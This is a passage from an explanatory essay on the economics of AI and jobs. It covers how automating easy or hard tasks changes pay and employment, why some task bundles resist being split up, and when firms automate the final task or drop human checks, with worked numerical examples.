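Accounting clerks and inventory clerks, for example, did work that looked equally easy to computerise in 1980. Accounting software took over filing, arithmetic and basic bookkeeping, leaving accounting clerks with the difficult reconciliations. Inventory systems and handheld scanners took over tracking and pricing, which had needed training, leaving inventory clerks with counting stock and filling shelves.

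| | Accounting clerks | Stock and inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the job that computers took over | Mostly the easier tasks | Mostly the harder tasks |
| Workers, 1980 | 1.62 million | 0.54 million |
| Workers, 2018 | 1.11 million (−32%) | 1.48 million (+175%) |
| Typical hourly pay, 1980, after inflation | $13.07 | $14.30 |
| Typical hourly pay, 2018, after inflation | $18.17 (+39%) | $12.43 (−13%) |

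Inventory clerks were the better-paid group in 1980. By 2018 accounting clerks earned almost half as much again as they did.

Expertise can't fully explain the changes in either group. If easier entry requirements alone had caused the growth in inventory clerks, employers would have had to hire about 7 percent more of them for every 1 percent fall in pay, which is a very large response. Online retailers were building warehouses in the same years, so demand for the work almost certainly grew as well. For accounting clerks, Autor and Thompson mention that software may have made them so productive that firms ran out of ledgers to reconcile, which is Bessen's saturated demand. Their model rules this out by assuming an elasticity above 1. Saturation would explain the lost jobs, but it wouldn't by itself explain why the remaining clerks earn more.

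### Measuring expertise from the words in a job description

To test the idea beyond two occupations, Autor and Thompson used the wording of official job descriptions to measure how expert each task is. A word counts as expert if it is rare and mostly used in writing about one subject. "Elasticity" is an expert word because it nearly always comes from economics. "Pernicious" is about as rare, but writers use it to describe almost anything. The word scores come from a guide to word frequency in 60,000 samples of text that American students read. A task's score is the average over the words in its description, and an occupation's score is the average over its tasks.

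The method works fairly well. Among occupations whose workers have similar education, one whose expertise score is a standard deviation higher (a standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average) paid about 14 percent more in 1980 and 17 percent more in 2018. But the method scores some tasks too low. In the journal version of *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson point out that a physicist's task of devising ways to test materials scores as fairly ordinary because the description uses plain words. Managers' tasks score too low for the same reason.

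To find out which tasks had disappeared, Autor and Thompson compared the 1977 edition of the government's *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* with O\*NET in 2018, using software that matches sentences by meaning. File clerks, for example, sort incoming material in both, but they operate a keypunch machine only in the 1977 edition. The comparison covers 303 occupations and measures separately how many tasks each occupation lost or gained and how much expertise those tasks required. Exposure scores combine these two changes.

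When an occupation's expertise score rose by a tenth of a standard deviation over a decade and its number of tasks stayed the same, its pay typically rose by nearly 2 percent relative to other occupations and its employment fell by about 5 percent. When the number of tasks grew by 10 percent and expertise stayed the same, pay rose by about 3 percent and employment by about 14 percent.

To check whether automation was behind this, they estimated how each occupation's score would have changed if it had lost all its routine tasks after 1977. Over the next four decades, pay fell in occupations where the routine tasks had been the hardest part of the job and rose where they had been the easier part. This helps explain why computers reduced employment in routine work without consistently lowering wages there.

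These are averages, and the theory is a poor guide to any single occupation. Changes in expertise alone account for only about 2 to 4 percent of the differences between occupations in how pay and employment changed. The test also measures difficulty differently from the model. In the model, the hardest remaining task determines who can enter an occupation. Removing the easy tasks doesn't change that, so the model predicts only that the occupation will lose ground relative to others. The data measure average difficulty, which does rise when the easy tasks are removed.

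Four occupations don't fit at all, and all four shrank drastically: telephone operators, lathe operators, and two groups of textile and office machine operators. Autor and Thompson assume that every occupation keeps some simple tasks that a machine can't do, which was probably close to false for these four. When no tasks remain, it no longer matters whether the lost tasks were the hard ones.

An occupation can also go through both kinds of change in turn. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) describes Amazon's warehouses, where software first took over the thinking and the company hired huge numbers of people to follow the software's instructions. Amazon is now trying to replace more than half a million of those jobs with robots that do the lifting and carrying. The remaining jobs could be fewer, more technical and better paid, but today's workers would benefit from the higher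 pay only if they get one of them.

The same automated task can be the hard part of one job and a chore in another. Junior developers have trained to write basic code, while senior engineers would rather not spend time on it. By this theory, an AI that writes basic code raises the senior engineer's pay and lowers the junior's, even though both are equally exposed on that task.

### Two people in the same occupation

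Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, argue that automation can affect workers with the same job title differently, as it does junior and senior developers. In their model, each worker has a different level of skill at each task and chooses the occupation where that mix pays best. The worker must then do all the tasks in the occupation, including those they are worse at. When machines take over one task, workers spend that time on the others, and their pay depends more on their skill at those.

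Two hypothetical lawyers each divide their time equally between documents and clients, and their output is the product of their two skills, each raised to the power of one half. The first has a skill of 9 with documents and 4 with clients, and the second has the reverse. Both have an output of 6 (the square root of 36), so they earn the same, say $60 an hour. Then AI takes over the documents. Ignoring anything that affects both equally, the first lawyer's pay falls to $40 and the second's rises to $90. Any exposure score for lawyers would be the same for both, because they had the same job and the same pay.

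To estimate the size of such differences, Freund and Mann needed to know people's skill at each task, which no survey records. They inferred it from pay and job choices in a long-running survey of Americans who were young in 1979. If someone has worked as both a software engineer and an economist, they can infer the person's coding skill from the engineering pay, then use that and the economist pay to infer writing skill. They grouped about 19,000 O\*NET tasks into 38 kinds and had a language model estimate how much time each occupation spends on each kind. Only 2 percent of occupations spend more than half their time on a single kind. They used the ratings from *GPTs are GPTs* to decide which kinds AI would take over. These were mostly information-processing tasks, which are common in office and administrative jobs.

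In the resulting projection, average pay in the most exposed occupations rises, but largely because different people now do the work. Workers who chose office jobs because they were good at processing information lose that advantage, move to their next-best occupation and take large pay cuts. Colleagues who are better at dealing with customers or coordinating work stay and earn more. The largest gains go to newcomers who would always have been good at the customer side of the job but whom the paperwork had kept out.

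Freund and Mann also find that skill at the tasks exposed to language models varies more from person to person than skill at the tasks exposed to industrial robots. The average outcome in an occupation should therefore be a worse guide to what happens to individual workers with AI than it was with robots.

These results are model projections, and no one has yet observed them in pay records. The skill estimates come from people who started work decades before chatbots. Freund and Mann also hold the price of each occupation's output constant. This isolates the effect of changing tasks but leaves out the mechanism behind the headcount formula. If customers bought little more at a lower price, some of the workers Freund and Mann count as winners would lose their jobs.

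Their argument affects how to read the accounting clerks' 39 percent raise. That figure compares the average pay of people who did the job in 1980 with that of people who did it in 2018. Autor and Thompson tried to separate higher pay for the same kind of worker from a change in who the workers were. They found signs of both, but their data were too imprecise to say how much each contributed. A clerk who was good at filing and lost the job in 1995 counts towards the fall in employment, but that person's later earnings don't affect the occupation's average pay.

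## Why are some tasks hard to separate from the rest of a job?

Suppose ten claims handlers each settle ten claims a week, at four hours a claim, and AI can do everything except the last 24 minutes of each. The firm could keep one handler to do those 24 minutes for all 100 claims in a 40-hour week, but that person would have to take over every claim without having worked on it. If reading the file and working out what the AI did takes 36 minutes a claim, the firm needs two and a half people. If it takes two hours, the firm needs six.

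### A model with two tasks

*Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) bases its theory of automation on the cost of separating tasks. The job in its model has two tasks, and AI can help with one of them. The firm can leave both tasks with the worker and use AI as an assistant, or let AI do one task alone and employ a person for the other. A job is a *strong bundle* if its tasks are costly to separate and a *weak bundle* if separating them is cheap.

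Suppose an adviser costs a firm $1 a minute and spends 40 minutes researching each case and 20 minutes advising the client, so a case costs $60. An AI assistant that costs $3 a case cuts the research to 15 minutes, which brings the total to $38. An AI that does all the research alone costs $8 a case, but the adviser then has to absorb its research as well as spend 20 minutes with the client. Separating the tasks is cheaper than using the assistant only if absorbing the research takes less than 10 minutes.

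The table applies the headcount formula to both kinds of job, assuming that competition passes all savings on to customers.

| | Before AI | Strong bundle (25-minute hand-off) | Weak bundle (2-minute hand-off) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest arrangement | Adviser alone | AI assists the adviser | AI does the research |
| Adviser's minutes per case | 60 | 35 | 22 |
| Price of a case | $60 | $38 | $30 |
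| Advisers' share of revenue | 100% | 92% | 73% |
| Advisers left of 100, elasticity 0.5 | – | 73 | 52 |
| Advisers left of 100, elasticity 1 | – | 92 | 73 |
| Advisers left of 100, elasticity 1.5 | – | 116 | 104 |
| Advisers left of 100, elasticity 2 | – | 145 | 147 |

Garicano and colleagues conclude that AI displaces people from weak bundles when demand for the product is inelastic enough, and that a strong bundle protects jobs and the workers' share of revenue. In the example, the weak bundle loses advisers unless the elasticity is above about 1.4. Even the strong bundle loses 27 of every 100 advisers at an elasticity of 0.5, because each adviser now handles more cases.

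In the Noahpinion post *Salarymen, specialists, and small businesses*, the economics writer Noah Smith interprets the model as implying that weak-bundle jobs decline only once demand is saturated, as jobs in cotton and steel did, while strong-bundle jobs last until AI is extremely good.

### What holds a bundle together

Garicano's essay *The task is not the job*, in his newsletter Silicon Continent, gives three reasons why tasks can be hard to separate from a job. One is that nobody can sort the work in advance. A customer who calls about a bug may have a much worse problem with the account, so a call centre can't send only the easy calls to AI. Suppose an easy call takes a human agent five minutes and AI handles it for almost nothing, but a difficult call has to move to a person halfway through. If the switch wastes five minutes, sending every call to the AI first saves time as long as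 fewer than half are difficult. If it wastes 20 minutes, because the customer is by then angry and has to explain everything again, fewer than one in five can be difficult.

Wu saw this problem at a customer service firm in Hangzhou that had used a specialised AI model for two years. The firm still relied on people to notice what customers weren't saying and to avoid conversations that could end up on social media. A senior manager said that separating this work from the routine calls would require "frequent switches between the AI and human modes" and cost too much.

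A bundle of tasks can also be strong because doing one improves another. Garicano gives the example of sales in *The Work AI Cannot Reach*, an interview on the investment firm William Blair's podcast. The person who makes the pitch has to understand the client, so a firm gains little by splitting the research and the pitch between two parties. The accountant in Trammell's *Workflows and Automation*, who keeps some of the bookkeeping, has a strong bundle for the same reason. Giving up a task makes such workers worse at the others, which is the opposite of the focus effect.

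Finally, tasks are hard to separate when one person must answer for the result. The economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz pointed out that when several people produce something together, it is hard to tell how much each contributed. If a person signs a report drafted by AI and it turns out to be wrong, the client can't easily tell whose mistake it was. Banks, regulators and boards therefore want a single person to be responsible for the whole result.

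Variety alone doesn't make a job safe from automation. *May Your Job Be Messy*, the journalist Peter Coy's piece on the 2026 book *Messy Jobs*, describes Garicano's example of a receptionist. Every visitor wants something different, but few requests are hard to meet, so a kiosk may still replace the receptionist. Garicano claims that a messy job protects its holder only when it is also mentally demanding.

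The theory would be easier to test if someone had measured the cost of separation directly for each occupation. Without those measurements, a bundle may be called strong only because the job survived. Garicano himself said in a July 2026 talk that economists lack good research on which bundles will last (summarised in Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs*, 2026).

### Authority and legal responsibility

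Some work consists of making decisions that no contract or procedure covers. A construction contract may set a March deadline for a building, but it won't specify who goes first when the electrician and the plumber need the same wall on the same day. The economists Oliver Hart and John Moore called the authority to make these decisions *residual decision rights*. Garicano argues that a person has to hold these rights, however good AI becomes at analysing the options.

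Garicano's reasons are mostly about how other people behave. Workers on the site know which electrician is unreliable and who refuses to work with whom. This knowledge gives them bargaining power, so they keep it from anyone they don't trust. The manager can lose the job or face a lawsuit, which gives others some assurance, but nobody can sue an AI agent or make an example of it by firing it. People also accept decisions they dislike more readily when someone accountable has heard them out. Garicano thinks this is why organisations hold so many meetings.

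These arguments explain why a firm needs somebody in charge better than they explain how many people it needs. A customer harmed by a firm's software can sue the firm, so the law doesn't always require an individual to take the blame. Where it does require a signature, signing takes very little time. One auditor could sign for many clients, unless the auditor had to redo much of the work to be confident enough to sign.

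In the conversation *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk asks what the remaining workers would earn. He says that if self-driving cars need ten supervisors and hardly anyone is qualified, those ten will be rich, but if they need a thousand and a million people are qualified, the wage will be very low. Garicano accepts the general point, telling William Blair that nurses who use AI for diagnosis will gain only if demand for nursing grows and some barriers to becoming a nurse remain.

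### The autonomy threshold

The *autonomy threshold* is the level of ability at which AI can do the work with no person involved. In Garicano's example, a car with cruise control still needs a driver, but a fully self-driving car does not. Better AI makes workers more productive until it reaches the threshold, after which they compete with AI that firms can copy almost without limit.

The effect on pay can therefore reverse suddenly. In Silicon Continent's *A New Year's letter to a young person*, Garicano predicts that people with simple jobs will become steadily more productive and better paid until their work is worth nothing. A junior support agent, for example, can use AI to draw on what senior colleagues know and get better every year, until the firm no longer needs the agent. *The Economics of Superabundant AI* (Garicano 2025) finds the same reversal in a formal model where computing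 power is plentiful. If every problem still needs a human act, all the income goes to people, though experts earn a smaller premium over everyone else. If AI can work alone, people who know less than it does lose their jobs, and people who know more keep working on the problems it can't solve.

How high the threshold is depends on the work. In the July talk, Garicano divided jobs into three tiers:

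- Jobs made of clean tasks with checkable results, such as writing a function to a precise specification. AI is already crossing the threshold here.
- Jobs that combine thinking with physical or social work, such as managing a store. Most of these are still below the threshold.
- Jobs that rest on authority and relationships, such as running a company or reorganising one around AI.

He expects the most exposed tier to remain a few percent of all jobs and most careers to stay in the middle tier. This is the weakest part of the argument because the size of each tier depends on separation costs, which nobody has measured.

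Whether a task can be separated from a job can depend on law as well as technical ability. Garicano points out that notaries in continental Europe survive because the law requires them and their lobby defends that law. He expects that, without such a requirement, AI will eventually work unsupervised even in fields where people fear mistakes.

### Travel agents, accountants and bookkeepers

The travel agent's job was a weak bundle, because searching for flights, comparing hotel rates and issuing tickets were easy to separate from the rest of the work. When online booking arrived, customers began doing these tasks themselves. Garicano's Silicon Continent essay cites figures from Ernie Tedeschi of Stripe Economics showing that employment of travel agents is more than 60 percent below its dot-com peak, but that average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87 percent of the private-sector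 average in 2000 to 99 percent in 2025. Garicano concludes that automation took the weak part of the job and left the strong part to the remaining agents, who moved upmarket, charging planning fees and joining luxury networks that offer upgrades and personal itineraries.

One reader of Silicon Continent asked whether the better pay only reflects which agents stayed. The figures are consistent with this. Suppose 100 agents earned, on average, 87 percent of the private-sector average. If the 60 who left had averaged 79 percent and the 40 who stayed had averaged 99 percent, the average would have risen to 99 percent without anyone getting a raise. Those who stayed would already have been earning 25 percent more than those who left, which is plausible in an occupation that included both ticket clerks and luxury specialists. At the other extreme, if pay had nothing to do with who left, those who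 stayed gained about 14 percent relative to other workers.

In Autor and Thompson's theory, losing the easy tasks both raises pay and shuts some workers out, which is a reason to expect both among agents. Separating the two effects would require data on hourly pay and records that follow individual agents, including those who left. Garicano writes that surviving agents earn more per hour, but weekly earnings also rise if part-timers leave or the remaining agents work longer.

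Even on the favourable reading, the occupation is much smaller. It has 40 percent as many workers as before, at 1.14 times their old relative pay, so travel agents as a group earn less than half of what they would have earned if their numbers had held steady and their pay had kept pace with the average.

In 2013, Frey and Osborne gave accountants and auditors a 94 percent probability of automation. Garicano reports that about 1.6 million still work in the US, at a median pay of $81,680, and that the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects their employment will grow 5 percent through 2034. In the same field, the Bureau projects a 6 percent fall in employment for bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks.

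He argues that recording transactions and reconciling ledgers is easy to separate from the rest of the work. An accountant's tasks are harder to separate, because the accountant works out how tax law applies to a particular client, signs audits that banks and regulators rely on, and is legally liable for them. The continued employment of accountants is better evidence for this than the projections, which are themselves forecasts. Still, Frey and Osborne set no firm date for their prediction, and steady demand for audits could have kept accountants employed even if their tasks were fairly easy to separate.

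A weak bundle doesn't always mean low pay. As the clerks' numbers fell, their typical pay rose because software had left them the harder tasks. How hard a task is to separate helps explain whether a firm takes it out of the job, but what the job then pays depends partly on how difficult the remaining tasks are.

### When firms redraw the job

The two-task model is about whether AI breaks up an existing job. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) models how firms decide which tasks go into each job. In Gans's model, a worker's wage depends on the most expert task in the job. A firm that gives easy tasks to an expert pays expert wages for them, but splitting the tasks between workers means paying the second worker to reconstruct what the first one did.

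Suppose a legal case needs three hours of document work, which a paralegal can do at $20 an hour, and one hour of advice from a lawyer at $60 an hour. If the lawyer does everything, the case costs $240. If the paralegal does the documents and the lawyer needs an hour to get up to date, it costs $180, so the firm employs both. AI could change this arrangement in several ways:

| What AI does | Lawyer does the rest alone | Paralegal and lawyer | Result |
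|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $240 | $180 | Firm employs both |
| Cuts document work to one hour | $120 | $140 | Lawyer absorbs the paralegal's work |
| Drafts the documents, with half an hour of direction from someone | $90 | $130 | Lawyer directs the AI, and the paralegal's job disappears |

In the last row, the lawyer can direct the AI without first having to catch up, because the lawyer already knows the client. This is an example of Gans's finding that keeping a top job intact can eliminate the junior role that used to do the automated task. The strong bundle protects the lawyer's job but eliminates the paralegal's, so counting only lawyers would miss the loss.

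The middle row doesn't require full automation. Demirer and colleagues find the same effect in their model, where shorter tasks make it cheaper to combine work in one job and shorter hand-offs make it cheaper to split it. AI can shorten both, so it doesn't always favour larger or smaller jobs. For example, if the lawyer needed three hours to get up to date, the firm would pay the lawyer $240 to do everything instead of paying $300 for two people. If an AI summary of the file cut those three hours to one, it would be worth hiring a paralegal, even though the AI had automated neither worker's task.

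Gans also finds that automating a task in the middle of a job tends to split the job if anyone can use the machine's output without knowing how it was produced. With a credit score, for example, one person can collect a borrower's documents and another can explain the decision. If running the machine takes knowledge that only the current worker has, automation tends to widen the job, as long as the number of separate jobs stays the same. Smith expects something similar in offices, where he thinks firms will hire generalists to fill whatever gaps AI leaves, because its weak spots keep changing.

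There is little direct evidence on whether firms are redrawing jobs this way. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the freelance marketplace Upwork, compared job postings that involve AI with other postings. The AI-related postings included slightly more tasks on average, and more combinations of tasks that clients had rarely requested together before generative AI. Their fixed-price budgets were about 52 percent higher than those of other postings in the same category and month. By contrast, postings for content writing, which clients can easily buy separately, fell more than twice as fast as postings overall over two years.

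This fits Gans's account, in which some work splits off while other work recombines. But clients post on Upwork only the work they can already hand to an outsider, so the study provides little evidence about tasks that firms have kept together because separating them costs too much.

### Can better AI pull a strong bundle apart?

Another reader of Silicon Continent objected that a bundle is strong only until its tasks become easy to separate, and that better AI would make that happen. An AI that remembers a client's history, handles unexpected requests and deals with several parties at once would remove most of the hand-off costs. In the adviser example, a case costs the firm $38 under either arrangement when the hand-off takes 10 minutes. If the hand-off is slightly shorter, the firm lets AI do the research, and the adviser's time per case drops from 35 minutes to 30. The price hardly changes,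 so no new customers make up for the reduced time per case, and one adviser in seven loses their job.

Garicano largely accepts this mechanism. In the July talk he called unbundling, rather than automation, the real threat to workers. If coordination gets easier, AI takes over more tasks until only a small part of the job is left. If that part takes little skill, many people compete for it and pay falls.

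He disagrees about how far better AI can lower the cost. In the conversation with Mounk, he argued that some of the knowledge that keeps a job's tasks together isn't written down, so a more intelligent machine still wouldn't have access to it. A contractor, for example, knows which electrician played tricks last time and what might get him to turn up. Mounk replied that an AI that heard all of a family's conversations could manage its appointments perfectly well. If Mounk is right, the obstacle is privacy and consent, which a firm may find easier to overcome with its employees than an AI company would with a family.

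Garicano's own experience suggests how quickly a task can become easier to hand over when the knowledge it requires is written down. He had spent six months building a system to collect and classify 46,000 speeches in the European Parliament on climate policy. He then gave Anthropic's Claude Code the project folder, which contained everything it needed, and asked for the same analysis of speeches about AI. It finished in six to ten hours.

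The reader also objected that the licences, registries and courts behind human accountability are a "policy artifact" that governments can change, and said that some of this change is already happening. Garicano agrees that AI could in principle acquire legal standing. But he answers that the institutions that let human managers hold authority took centuries to build, and that until AI has equivalents, some person will have to make the final decisions. This is a reason to expect slow change, but a government could drop a particular signature requirement without recreating all those institutions. It could let a company take responsibility for its AI's work, as companies already do for their employees' work.

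Making tasks easier to separate could also create jobs. In Garicano's 2025 model, firms have to pay to package a messy need as a clean task for AI, which means specifying the work, supplying the data, checking the result and arranging who is liable. If a solved problem is worth $1 and AI solves 80 percent of problems, firms keep creating new tasks as long as each one costs less than 80 cents to package. Computing power then stays scarce, and people are worth employing because they save it. Clearer liability rules would lower the packaging cost and so support employment in this model, but they would also make it cheaper to take a task away from the person who now signs for it.

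## When does it pay to automate the last task too?

Suppose AI already does nineteen of a job's twenty tasks, and the firm is deciding whether to automate the twentieth. Doing so would save the worker's whole wage. It would also remove the last person who could notice a mistake, so the AI would have to be reliable enough to work alone. Reliability gets more expensive the closer it comes to perfect.

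### The price of accuracy

Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, model a firm that decides how accurate to make its AI, as well as whether to use AI at all. Suppose a task costs the firm *W* a year in wages, and a share δ of the work is of a kind that AI could do. If the AI saves a share *r* of that work, the firm's total cost is

(1 − δ × *r*) × *W* + *K*

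where *K* is the cost of the AI:

*K* = *F* + *c*₁ × *D* + *c*₂ × *M* × *T* + *c*₃ × *I*

*F* is the cost of the engineers who build and maintain the system. *D* is the number of training examples, *M* the size of the model, *T* the number of training steps, and *I* the computing time the system uses once it is deployed. Each *c* is a price. More data, a larger model and longer training all make the AI more accurate, but each addition helps less than the one before.

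Li and colleagues convert accuracy to *r* by assuming that people's working time is proportional to the uncertainty they have to resolve. If an object could be any of eight equally likely kinds, identifying it takes three yes-or-no questions. An AI that narrows the choice to two kinds leaves one question, so it saves two-thirds of the work. The psychological evidence comes largely from quick choices and reading, so the assumption is less well supported for a judgement that takes an hour.

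They then trained an image-recognition model in 80 different set-ups and fitted a curve to the results. Going from a small set-up to a medium one takes four times as much data and a hundred times as much training computation. This raises the share of labour saved from 80 to 91 percent when the AI has to tell two kinds of object apart, and from 35 to 75 percent when there are 500 kinds. With two kinds, then, the firm pays for a hundredfold increase in computation to remove about half of the remaining human work.

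Li and colleagues applied the model to 420 tasks in 263 US occupations that depend on looking at things, such as inspecting baggage. They asked 3,778 people who knew these occupations how often workers make mistakes, and used the answers to set the accuracy that the AI has to match. GPT-4o estimated how many things a worker has to identify in each task and how many kinds the worker has to tell apart, and researchers checked its estimates. The table divides up the pay for the visual work that AI could technically do.

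| Who uses each AI system | Pay saved by full automation | Pay saved by partial automation | Pay that still goes to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm | 2.4% | 8.4% | 89.2% |
| The whole economy | 95.8% | 3.8% | 0.4% |

Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the cheapest arrangement in the long run, not just a stage on the way to full automation. The first row supports this conclusion, since partial automation accounts for more than three-quarters of the savings there, but the second row does not. An invented example shows why the results differ. A firm pays people $200,000 a year to sort images. An AI that saves 80 percent of the work costs $50,000 a year, and one accurate enough to save all of it costs $500,000, however many firms use it.

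| Firms sharing the AI | Their wages for the task | Yearly gain from the 80 percent AI | Yearly gain from the fully accurate AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200,000 | $110,000 | −$300,000 |
| 5 | $1,000,000 | $750,000 | $500,000 |
| 20 | $4,000,000 | $3,150,000 | $3,500,000 |

Accuracy costs the same whether one firm uses it or twenty, but the wages it saves grow with each firm that joins. Full automation is the better choice once at least twelve firms have joined.

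The task's complexity also matters. In the model, with one system per industry group, AI takes over about 24 percent of airport security screeners' working time, nearly all of it through full automation, because most of their visual tasks involve a handful of categories. Zoologists spend about 13 percent of their time on visual tasks, one of which is classifying animals among some 260 kinds. The model automates less than half of that time, all of it through partial automation.

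In this study, "full automation" means automating only the visual part of a task. The study estimates the cost of systems that each firm or group trains for itself, which may overstate the cost where a general model is already good enough. It also counts an AI as ready once it makes no more mistakes than people do, although an employer might worry more about the AI's mistakes if they were harder to predict.

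### Why large firms go first

Brookings' *The Last Mile Problem in AI* distinguishes the cost of training a general model from the cost of customising it for one "last mile" application. AI companies spread the training cost over all their customers, but a firm with an unusual process may have to pay for customisation itself. That expense is easier to justify if many workers do the task.

Lashkari, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Scale*, estimate that scale explains about 63 percent of the differences between visual tasks in how well AI competes with people. Allowing for falling computing prices, they project that 23 percent of US firms, employing 60 percent of workers, will have automated some of this work by 2035. They also project that labour's share of income will fall and then recover, because AI replaces people easily at first and less easily later.

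### The wage that the last task protects

Imas describes an opposing incentive. Suppose automating a task costs $10 million, including software, staff training and connecting it to the firm's other systems. Imas argues that a firm has much more reason to spend this on the only task left in a job than on one task of twenty, because only in the first case can it stop paying the worker.

To put numbers on this, suppose that 100 workers cost a firm $8 million a year and that their twenty tasks take equal time.

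| What the firm automates | Jobs it can cut | Saving per year | Time to recover $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task of twenty, if it can pool the freed hours | 5 | $400,000 | 25 years |
| One task of twenty, if every worker has to stay | 0 | $0 | Never |
| The last task, with all 100 workers still employed | 100 | $8 million | 15 months |
| The last task, after the firm has already cut down to five workers | 5 | $400,000 | 25 years |

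The last row is a problem for Imas's argument. If the firm cut jobs as it automated the first nineteen tasks, automating the twentieth saves no more than automating any of the others did. The firm has an extra incentive to automate the last task only if it kept workers on the payroll while machines took over most of their work.

A firm may still pay for a full day's work after automating most of a job because workers do the last task better when they have more time for it, as in Gans and Goldfarb's model. The firm loses that improvement if it replaces them, and in the model a machine had to be many times better than the original worker to make up for it. The firm may also pay for a full day because each shop, vehicle or night shift needs one person, however little there is to do. A hotel that needs someone at the desk all night pays for the whole shift even if only one guest arrives. The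 incentive to automate the last task is strongest in jobs like this, where the firm gains little from the worker's spare time. Imas's main example is long-haul truck driving.

Imas also notes that firms are more likely to automate when labour gets more expensive. Partial automation can make the remaining workers more valuable and raise their pay, which increases the savings from automating the last task. If the pay of the 100 remaining workers doubled, the firm would recover its $10 million in seven and a half months.

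### Why AI may get a step that people do better

So far the firm has judged the last task by itself. In the chain model of Demirer and colleagues, where a person checks only the end of a run of AI steps, the tasks next to it matter too. If a check takes *t* minutes and the AI succeeds at the steps with probabilities *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on, the person's expected time is

*t* ÷ (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × …)

because an AI that succeeds half the time needs two attempts on average, and each attempt needs a check.

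Suppose a check takes 2 minutes. Step A takes a person 3 minutes, and AI gets it right 60 percent of the time. Step B takes a person 5 minutes, and AI gets it right 90 percent of the time.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Person's time |
|---|---|---|
| Person does A, AI does B | 3 + 2/0.9 | 5.2 minutes |
| AI does both, with a check after each | 2/0.6 + 2/0.9 | 5.6 minutes |
| AI does both, with one check at the end | 2/(0.6 × 0.9) | 3.7 minutes |

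Taken alone, A should stay with the person, because doing it by hand takes 3 minutes and checking the AI's attempts would take 3.3. But adding A to the AI's run raises the checking time from 2.2 to 3.7 minutes, and that extra 1.5 minutes is half the time it takes to do A by hand. The firm would hand A over to the AI even if the AI got it right only 43 percent of the time.

A step can also go to AI because it stands between two others. Demirer and colleagues give this example, with times in minutes:

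| Step | By hand | One check of the AI's work | AI success rate | Cheapest alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% | By hand, 25 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | By hand, 6 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% | AI, 4.4 |

If a firm chooses the best option for each of the three steps separately, the work takes 35.4 minutes of a person's time. Giving all three steps to AI, with one check at the end, takes 15.6 minutes. The firm gives AI the second step even though AI fails at it seven times in ten, because keeping a person there would mean checking or redoing the time-consuming first step. If automating the second step didn't save time on the first, the firm would leave the second step to a person.

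Both results depend on the final check. The model assumes that checking a long run takes no longer than checking its last step. In the example with steps A and B, that check takes 2 minutes, and the chain stops being worthwhile if it takes more than 2.8. The model also assumes that the check catches every failure. In the three-step example, the AI produces about three bad results for each good one, so if the checker missed one bad result in twenty, about one in eight approved results would be bad. Chains are therefore much better suited to work where an early mistake is easy to see at the end, such as a program that either runs or doesn't, than to an audit.

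A chain still needs a person to check its last step. But that worker needs only enough skill for that check, and Demirer and colleagues point out that the firm might hire someone less skilled to do it. A specialist whose hard step is automated in the middle of a chain can therefore lose the job even though the work still needs a person.

### When the firm drops the check

The check then becomes the last human task. Whether the firm drops it depends on how often the AI fails and how much a failure costs. If a check costs $2, the firm saves money by dropping it whenever the expected loss from bad results is less than $2 per skipped check.

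| How often the whole run succeeds | The firm drops the check if a bad result costs it less than |
|---|---|
| 54% | $8 |
| 90% | $22 |
| 99% | $202 |
| 99.9% | $2,002 |

A shop could probably leave product descriptions unchecked at 90 percent accuracy, but a hospital could not leave scans unchecked even at 99.9 percent, since a missed tumour costs far more than $2,002.

High success rates are hard to reach in long runs of steps. If AI gets each of ten steps right 99 percent of the time, the whole run succeeds about 90 percent of the time. To raise that to 99 percent, AI has to cut its errors to a tenth and get each step right 99.9 percent of the time. Li and colleagues estimate that accuracy gets most expensive in this range. A firm may therefore automate nearly all of the work quite early but keep a person checking it for much longer.

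### Do people already use AI in chains?

The signs of chaining that Demirer and colleagues found in exposure ratings and Claude records come from tests of three predictions. They had two sets of workflows to work with, which have opposite weaknesses:

| | O\*NET occupations | Documented business processes |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 872 occupations | 525 processes, 13,482 steps |
| Who put the steps in order | A language model | Practitioners |
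| Steps that AI could do | 44% | 12% |
| Steps that people used AI for | 13% | 4% |

The business processes come from a catalogue kept by APQC, a productivity organisation. Its steps have no AI ratings, so Demirer and colleagues gave each one the rating of the most similar O\*NET task. Many steps had no good match, which is partly why the percentages are so low.

The model predicts that the steps AI does should be next to each other. The average unbroken run of AI steps was 1.45 steps long in the occupations and 1.16 in the business processes, both longer than in 1,000 random reshufflings of the same steps. But even an average of 1.45 means that most runs are a single step, so long chains are rare.

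AI should also be more likely to do a step if it does the steps beside it. To test this, the team compared similar tasks in different occupations, using 10,708 tasks in 1,748 types of activity. AI was 11 percentage points more likely to do a step if it also did the one immediately before or after. The difference fell to between 4 and 6 points when the team compared only occupations in the same family, or tasks of the same type, which is still large given that AI does 13 percent of all tasks. Steps two places away made almost no difference in these stricter comparisons, as one would expect if most chains are short. The business processes had too few comparable steps for this test.

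The last prediction is that AI does less of the work when the steps it could do are scattered. One of the paper's examples has four steps, two that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If the two easy steps are side by side, the firm gives both to AI, which cuts the person's time from 28 minutes to about 24. If the hard steps separate them, each easy step needs its own check, and the firm uses no AI. An exposure score would be 50 percent in both cases.

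The data on business processes fit this prediction. Among processes with the same share of steps that AI could do, those where these steps were more scattered used AI for less of the work. One standard deviation more scattering went with 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations less AI use. For occupations, the estimates had the expected sign but were close to zero and could easily be due to chance. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the effect is visible only where someone has recorded the true order of the steps. That is plausible, but the evidence for the effect then comes only from operational processes such as procurement and order management, and it relies on borrowed AI ratings.

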